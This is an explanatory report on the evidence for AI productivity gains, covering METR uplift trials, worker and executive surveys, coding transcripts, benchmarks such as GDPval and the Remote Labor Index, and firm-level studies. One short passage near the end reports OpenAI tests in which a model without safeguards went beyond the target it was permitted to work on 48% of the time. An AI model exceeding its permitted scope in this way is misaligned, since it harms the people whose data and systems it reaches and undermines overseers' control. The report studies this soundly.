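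TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of what the trial had observed. This raised the estimated speedup to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large gains. The true speedup could still be higher, because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on tasks that never entered the trial. METR notes that only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers include the most active users of AI.

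The first trial probably had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. These choices may explain some of the 19% slowdown.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids both refusals and missing tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI and worked on the same problem, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

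That is a large gain between two models, but it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The pilot also covers a single task with a clear score, and AI tends to do well when it can check its own progress. The design might work best for tracking improvement from one model to the next, now that comparisons with work done without AI have become unpopular and expensive.

### Why greater speed isn't the same as greater value

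As trials have become harder to run, researchers have gone back to asking people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked, in three differently worded questions, how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

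The respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first METR trial was under way in March 2025, and its developers were taking longer with AI than without it. The two groups did different work, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the trial's result is a reason for caution about the respondents' estimates.

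Speed can rise much more than value because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. METR calls this task substitution. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on work that AI doesn't speed up. In the last hour, the researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The whole day's work would have taken 27 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.4 times as fast. But the dashboard helps the project only about as much as two hours of ordinary work would, so the day is worth nine ordinary hours instead of eight, a gain of 12.5%. The researcher would still be right to say that the work would have taken 3.4 times as long without AI.

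METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", meaning work that people take on only because AI has made it less time-consuming. METR (2026) uses a simpler example to show how much the measures can differ. A software engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

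| Work to compare | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| The new day's work (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 | 8 | 50% |

Measuring the gain on the old day's work gives too low a figure because the engineer can now do more of the tasks that have become faster. Measuring it on the new day's work gives too high a figure because nobody would have written eight pull requests when each one took longer. The gain in value lies in between, and its size depends on how useful the additional pull requests are. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both, the gain is 41%.

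The three figures move further apart as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request took five hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, they become 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work. The engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast while creating a little over twice as much value.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) work through the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*. The problem resembles an old one in measuring inflation. When beef becomes more expensive and people buy more chicken, the measured rise in their cost of living depends on whether statisticians price the old shopping basket or the new one. The ordering of the three measures holds only if people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. The first METR trial suggests that some developers break this assumption by continuing to use AI on tasks where it slows them down.

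Even the survey's lower figures for value are probably too high. METR found its participants through GitHub, universities, its own networks and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Those who replied may well be more enthusiastic about AI than most. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may be overcorrecting. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

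The survey also asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29%. This suggests that people find AI very useful, but METR considers it weak evidence because nobody had to pay and the answers varied widely.

### Estimates from transcripts and code

Records of programmers' work with AI avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. In January 2026, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. It asked an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, and divided that by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times.

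METR treats these numbers as soft upper bounds. In a check against 34 human estimates, the AI model's time estimates were usually longer. The sessions also include only work for which staff chose to use Claude Code, which leaves out meetings and most of what AI does badly. A researcher who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings gets 20 hours of work done in eight, or 2.5 times as much. Task substitution also affects the numbers. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and found that about half were work they wouldn't have done without AI, and that this work made up 47% of the estimated time.

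The person with the highest figure typically had more than two agents working at once, while the others mostly used one at a time. METR's trials assigned tasks one by one, so they may miss gains from running several agents in parallel. The transcripts don't show whether those gains are real or whether the additional agents were doing less important work.

The research group Epoch AI used a similar method on OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted pull request would take an engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each day that each of the project's 41 core contributors worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents about two of only 101 working days, and the share fell to 1% or less in late 2025 before it rose. The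 three models' estimates also varied widely, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. The increase during 2026 is still hard to explain without AI, though Epoch AI treats its estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved.

The largest figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the detailed figures compare with 2024.) Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

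Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of that code also wouldn't exist without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so Claude didn't save it that much time.

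A March 2026 poll asked 130 Anthropic research employees how much more they produced with AI than without it, and told them to count only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research on how people overestimate these gains.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what eight times as much code would imply for the total output of an Anthropic researcher. The simplest version of the calculation, which uses a standard formula for combining two kinds of work, is

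*gain in total output = (gain in code output) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI gives them no help with anything else, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The formula assumes that more code helps, but by less and less if thinking and planning don't keep up. Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, and the answer stayed within about 3% of 2.8 over a wide range.

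Assumptions about the code itself matter more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines, though the uncertainty was wide. If the same were true at Anthropic, adjusting for the extra lines would shrink the eightfold rise in code to about 4.4 times, and the gain per researcher to roughly twofold. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times and adds that others at METR disagree.

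The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most. Kwa acknowledges that writing code may be more fun with AI, in which case people would write more code than the research needs. But the estimate leaves out any help with reading, analysis or writing, so the gain could also be larger. It applies to each researcher's output, while Anthropic's overall progress also depends on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes to AI about 80% of a rough doubling in the pace of that overall progress.

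Anthropic is an unusual company, and studies of ordinary developers show much smaller increases in finished software than in code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Those developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than developers without AI. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise in proportion.

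## How much work AI can finish without a person

AI can help people work faster, but researchers also test how much work it could do in their place. They give AI agents the same assignments as professionals and compare the results, which vary widely between tests. On one well-known test, AI matches or beats professionals on about three quarters of tasks, and on another it does so on fewer than one project in six.

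### Office tasks judged by professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, which take professionals about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a spreadsheet quote for a client from a price list, following World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. A model's score is the share of tasks on which it wins or ties.

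In the first results, the older GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Experts preferred the model's work on 60% of tasks and called a tie on 14%.

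Progress since then is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against each other rather than against professionals. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The points work like chess ratings, so Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each document. It took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

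### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from real jobs. It has 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One project, a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

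The AI gets the client's brief and files, works alone and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare this product with the freelancer's. They count the project as automated only if a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good.

The best agent did this on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did it on 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

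Some of that rise comes from better test conditions. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But the scores of the three new models, which all had this help, still differed by a factor of 2.5, so the model matters too.

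Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Most attempts failed, so if it had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with the average of about $600 that the original clients paid. The real cost was probably lower, and prices are falling.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task AI can complete, where "long" means the time a skilled person would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the institute pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, mostly with automatic scoring, and fits a curve to the results:

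*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

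GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the data fit anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March that looked too low.

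The test had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier than it looked.

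*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that METR added in November 2026. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

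### Why the scores are so far apart

| Measure | Work tested | Typical human time | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office documents and research | 7 hours | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Software tasks with checkable answers | Minutes to more than 8 hours | 2.3 hours (August 2025) | About 12 hours (early 2026) |

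The freelance projects take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but length explains little of the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate didn't fall on the projects that had taken freelancers longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet it fails at transcribing music or playtesting a video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The type of work matters more, because models handle text much better than images, sound and 3D objects, which make up most of the RLI.

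The tests also differ in how much they leave for the worker to figure out. A GDPval prompt contains or points to everything the AI needs, and the AI delivers its work in a single attempt, without asking the client questions. Office workers search through old files, discover that two people want different things and revise their work. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, recreates some of this by hiding the relevant documents for investment banking, consulting and legal tasks among files from unrelated projects. Its tasks take experts about two hours, but the top score in February 2026 was 30%. Mercor deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, though, so the unrelated files probably explain only part of the low score.

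METR finds something similar in software. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automated tests. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

### Half the time or nearly every time

Success half the time is a strange standard for work. Few firms would keep an accountant who got half the tax returns right. A system that is right 95% of the time sounds much better, but small errors compound when a job has many steps. If each of 20 steps has to go right and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

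*0.95^20 ≈ 0.36*

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To finish the whole job 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. If a reviewer catches and fixes four out of five mistakes as they happen, the share of steps done correctly rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance of finishing the job more than doubles.

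Real agents don't fit this model exactly. They correct some of their own mistakes, so the calculation is too pessimistic. Their failures also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

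METR's curve also shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when a firm needs more reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and *k* is 0.7, its 80% horizon is 66 minutes and its 90% horizon is 21 minutes. These shorter horizons are less certain than they look, because METR (2026) fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results and doesn't estimate the 80% horizon separately.

Evidence from real work suggests that the drop can be even steeper. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own staff's work. METR has no reliable measurement for the newest models, so Naam starts from an estimate based on their scores in other tests, which puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its in-house work, which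 implies a horizon of roughly 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies roughly 9 minutes.

Those ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare the best models anywhere with the ones two companies were using. Matching the models lowers the ratios to 33 and 41. The benchmark figures are still reconstructions, and staff may ask for things that nobody could do, which would lower the in-house figures. But even a tenfold gap would make a horizon measured on clean tasks a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over unsupervised.

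### Automation in real use

OpenAI's own research is one of the best-documented cases. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). According to company figures from November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The multi-day tasks are therefore best cases rather than typical results.

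The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. But it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

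In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were answering phones. The bank apologised in August and withdrew the cuts.

Klarna's figure of 700 converts conversations into working time and doesn't count people who lost their jobs. The share of chats that AI handles can also overstate its share of the work, because AI tends to take the easy ones. Suppose a support team handles 900 chats a day, of which 600 are simple and take 4 minutes each and 300 are difficult and take 16. An AI that handles all the simple chats automates two thirds of the conversations but only a third of the work, 40 hours out of 120. The company still needs people for the other 80 hours, and their average chat is now much harder. The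 automation shares in Claude's usage logs have the same limitation, since they also count conversations.

AI does best without supervision on tasks where a computer can check the result. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well when a program can score each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. A computer can also check an attempt to rebuild a finished program's source code, by compiling the new code and comparing the result with the original program. An agent can run the same check while it works and keep trying until the two match. Routine office processes are partly checkable too, and GPT-6 Astra scores 69% on Artificial Analysis's version of a business workflow test by the automation company Zapier, up from 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

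### What still needs a person

Much of the work that still needs a person is deciding what to do. In November 2026, METR tested models by asking them to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People disagree about whether progress on tasks with checkable results will carry over to work like this. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

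Somebody also has to check the work, and that affects whether delegating it saves any time. If an attempt that fails is worthless, handing a task to AI saves time on average only when

*time to check the result < chance of success × time to do the task by hand*

With Fable 5's 15.8% success rate and an average freelance project of 29 hours, trying AI first saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than about 4.6 hours. A client who can spot a bad logo in a minute should let AI try first, even though it will usually fail. A client who needs a day to find out whether a building plan is sound should probably not. Delegation is more attractive than this calculation suggests when partly finished work is useful, and less attractive when the client misses a mistake.

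Firms can't yet hand the checking to AI either, at least for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human evaluators on older models. It ranked newer models in nearly the right order but was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Spotting this requires opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, which AI is still bad at.

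An unsupervised agent may also do things nobody asked for. OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one test, but a firm that gives an agent access to its customer records is still liable for what the agent does with them.

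Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and verifying it, as many programmers already do. In occupations where the law requires a licensed person to sign, such as auditing, better AI could greatly reduce the hours of work behind each signature. The number of auditors a firm needs would then depend on how long a careful check takes.

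## Why gains on single tasks shrink inside firms

Suppose AI halves the time a worker needs for tasks that fill 30% of the job. In a 40-hour week, 12 hours of work now take six, so the whole job takes 34 hours, or 15% less. If the worker fills the six free hours with more of the same mix of work, output rises by about 18%, because 40 divided by 34 is 1.18. If the worker puts only a quarter of those hours to use, output rises by about 4%. In general,

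*gain in output = share of saved time put to use × hours saved ÷ hours the old work still takes*

In the second case that is 0.25 × 6 ÷ 34, or about 4.4%. Even if AI did the 12 hours of tasks instantly, the other 28 hours of work would remain, so output could rise by at most 43%.

Workers may not use the time they save to produce more. Ten free minutes between two meetings can be too short to start another task. Salaried staff may have little reason to tell a manager that they finished early. Some people spend the time improving their work, which customers may like without paying more for it. An accountant who finishes a tax return early can't start another if no other client is waiting.

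### Checking, rework and queues

The arithmetic so far holds only if work done with AI is as good as work done without it. Suppose the worker used to spend the 12 hours on 12 documents. With AI, each document takes half an hour, but the worker also spends ten minutes checking each one, which adds two hours a week. One document comes back with a mistake, and the worker spends an hour rewriting it without AI.

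| | Hours for the old week's work | Output gain if all saved time is used | Output gain if a quarter is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves the time for 12 documents | 34 | 18% | 4.4% |
| With two hours of checking | 36 | 11% | 2.8% |
| With an hour of rework as well | 37 | 8% | 2.0% |

A tool that doubles the speed of a task can raise a worker's output by only about 2% if the task takes up 4% of their working time. If a colleague has to fix a mistake made with the tool, the worker's own estimate of the time saved won't include the colleague's time.

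Gains also shrink when faster work has to wait for someone else's approval. Suppose a team of analysts sends its manager 32 reports a week, and the manager, who works 40 hours, needs an average of an hour to approve each one. The manager is then busy 80% of the time. In a simple model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, the average report comes back after five working hours. If AI lets the analysts write 38 reports a week, the manager is busy 95% of the time and the average report takes 20 hours to come back. Above 40 reports a week, the backlog keeps growing and the team's output stays at 40 however fast the analysts write.

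AI tools, for example, raised software developers' coding activity far more than the number of releases they published. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, gives the more everyday example of a meeting. Two people still have to find a time and then turn up, which takes as long as it did four years ago.

### The cost of reorganising work

A firm can get around such bottlenecks, for example by letting more people approve reports or by dropping approval for routine ones. Changes like these take staff time. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson lists training workers, restructuring the organisation and designing new business processes among the things firms must pay for before AI works well. Standard accounts don't count this work as investment, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

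Adopting AI can easily take more time than it saves at first. Suppose that in a firm of 100 people, four spend a year choosing AI tools and redesigning work, and the other 96 each spend 1% of their hours in training. The firm loses about 5% of its normal working time, so AI has to make the remaining hours about 5% more productive to keep output where it was.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks firms fall into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Some have become less productive for now, because they employ many people to work out how to use AI and have no extra output yet. Most barely use it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained substantially. These are his impressions, not survey results, but Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton who spent time inside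 several firms adopting AI, came to a similar view. He told Fortune (2026) that the gains are real but expensive and hard to get.

Many firms haven't started on this work. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), most firms in the bank's region that used AI described their use as experimental or limited, though they did save time on administrative and routine tasks. Firms that didn't use AI cited gaps in skills, data or technical infrastructure, or saw no business need.

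### What executives report

The broadest evidence on how these effects add up within firms comes from a survey of executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries how AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the past three years. The executives could choose a large or small rise, a large or small fall, or no impact, with 5% dividing small from large.

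About 89% of executives reported no impact. Yotzov and colleagues counted small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, which gives an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. That works out to about 2.6% for the 11% of firms that reported any effect. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small rise and 12% a large one, for an average of 1.4%. American executives expected the largest average rise, 2.3%.

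The gains seem to be growing. In the Bank of England survey that supplied the British answers, the gain so far was under 0.3%. By November 2026, British firms put it at around 0.5% over three years, according to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026).

At almost the same time, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American firms, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The median firm had 118 employees. The researchers asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also calculated the change in revenue per worker by subtracting the reported effect of AI on employment from its reported effect on revenue.

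| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, from their other answers | +0.6% | +1.8% |

The same people gave answers about the same firms that differ by a factor of three for 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags because staff get faster or do better work before sales rise. In every sector, the reported gain for 2025 is about the same as the revenue gain executives expect for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives may be optimistic.

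Another possible explanation for the gap is that workers didn't use the time they saved to produce anything the firm could sell. In the Real-Time Population Survey, American workers estimated that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. If they put a quarter of that time to use, output would rise by about 0.6%, the same as the revenue figure. The match is partly luck, because the surveys cover different people and dates, but it shows that the two kinds of survey answer can be consistent. Falling prices could also matter. Lichtenberg reports that Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, expects that things AI makes more abundant will probably become less valuable. If anyone can easily produce marketing material, a firm might make more of it per worker without earning more money.

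Or the executives may have overestimated how much faster their staff work, as METR's programmers did about their own tasks. Finance executives know their firm's revenue and headcount, but nobody can look up what revenue would have been without AI. Both research teams found that their respondents' past forecasts had predicted their firms' sales well. That is reassuring about their general competence, but estimating how much of those sales is due to AI is a different skill.

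Executives' survey answers could overstate or understate the gains from AI. Executives may credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway, or miss small savings by staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone. The answer categories may also hide small gains, since an executive whose firm gained half a per cent would probably choose "no impact". I trust these surveys to show that the average gain is small, but much less to show whether it is 0.3% or 1%.

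### Do adopters gain, or do better firms adopt?

Comparing firms' accounts avoids relying on people's estimates, but it has a selection problem, because firms that adopt AI already differed from those that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying British firms were more likely to use AI.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this problem. It matches financial accounts with an annual survey of about 12,000 European firms outside finance from 2019 to 2024, which asked whether the firm used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in any part of its business.

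Firms that used these technologies had sales per employee about 16% higher than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. Once Aldasoro and colleagues also accounted for total assets, investment, profitability and debt, the gap shrank to 2.8%. The original gap therefore mostly reflected other differences between the firms.

To get closer to cause and effect, they matched each European firm with the five American firms in their sample that were most similar in industry, size, investment per employee, innovation, use of bond or equity finance, and formal performance tracking by managers. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it was. They reasoned that American firms' decisions can't depend on anything peculiar to one European firm. This gave an estimated gain of 4.1%, though the data would fit anything from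 about 0.4% to 8%.

I find the 4.1% less convincing as a causal estimate than the paper suggests. A European firm counts as an adopter here largely because it innovates, invests heavily and monitors its performance, and such firms may well be more productive even without AI. The comparison controls for growth in the firm's assets but not for innovation or monitoring, so the 4.1% could include the effect of good management.

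The survey also provides little evidence about chatbots, because its definition of AI covers older machine learning and process automation, and ChatGPT came out late in the fourth of the six survey years. The researchers did not ask what firms expected to gain later.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening because they found no fall in employment, but a firm that became more efficient with the same staff would also show no fall. Baslandze and colleagues, who asked about capital directly, estimated that capital deepening explains only about 15% of the gain in revenue per worker. Most firms rent AI by subscription, so they have little new capital.

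### What executives tell investors

Executives of listed companies also discuss AI on earnings calls, where they present results to investors. Ozkan and two colleagues analysed about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 American firms between 2000 and 2025 for the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). They searched for words related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and used a language model to identify whether each sentence was about AI and whether it described the past or the future.

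On earnings calls, the share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI described future gains, compared with 74% of those that didn't. Lichtenberg adds that the 95% share has held steady since 2023.

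This steadiness suggests that the gains executives promised in 2023 did not arrive on schedule. Investors like to hear about savings already made, so executives would presumably have mentioned them by 2025. Newer promises could be hiding some reports of realized gains, but specific figures are also rare. Goldman Sachs found that 54% of management teams at S&P 500 companies linked AI to productivity and efficiency on their calls, while 10% quantified its effect for a particular use and 1% quantified its effect on earnings, Fortune reported in March 2026.

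Firms that speak positively about AI have also raised their spending on research and equipment, a link that St. Louis Fed researchers didn't find when they first looked in 2024. These firms evidently believe what they say, though the biggest increases come from technology companies building AI infrastructure.

### What firms with larger gains did differently

Spending more on AI doesn't seem to be enough to produce larger gains. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that invested in AI in 2025 had revenue gains about one percentage point larger than firms that didn't. But among the firms that invested, those that spent more had no clearly larger gains that year.

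Firms' reasons for investing in AI mattered more. Firms that rated new or better products as a very important reason to invest had revenue gains 0.8 points larger than other investors, and so did firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. The customer result seems to come mainly from smaller firms. Firms that invested to make production more efficient reported gains in output per worker that were 1.1 points larger, but their revenue per worker rose no faster than other firms'.

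This is roughly what one would expect, because a better product can bring in revenue directly, while an hour saved in the back office doesn't raise profit until the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Some of the additional revenue may have come from competitors, though, and that part would not be a gain for the industry as a whole.

Training also goes with larger gains. In the European data, AI's estimated effect on sales per employee was 5.9 percentage points larger for every additional 1% of total assets a firm invested in training, and 2.4 points larger for the same investment in software and data. An extra 1% is a large increase in training, equal to €100,000 a year for a firm with €10 million in assets. Spending on reorganising business processes made no clear difference, which doesn't fit the common view that reorganisation is the key. However, the survey may measure this spending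 badly, because much of it is staff time that no one records as investment.

Gains also depend on firm size. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated a gain of about 8% for firms with at least 250 employees and 4% for those with 50 to 249, and found no clear gain for smaller firms. Large firms can spread the cost of training and data systems over more workers.

Management probably plays a part too, although the evidence is more about adoption than results. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) found that workers in Europe and the US use AI more where firms actively encourage it, and that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff. None of these studies assigned training or encouragement at random, so well-run firms may do both and also get more out of AI for other reasons.

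## The investment boom and its effect on GDP and prices

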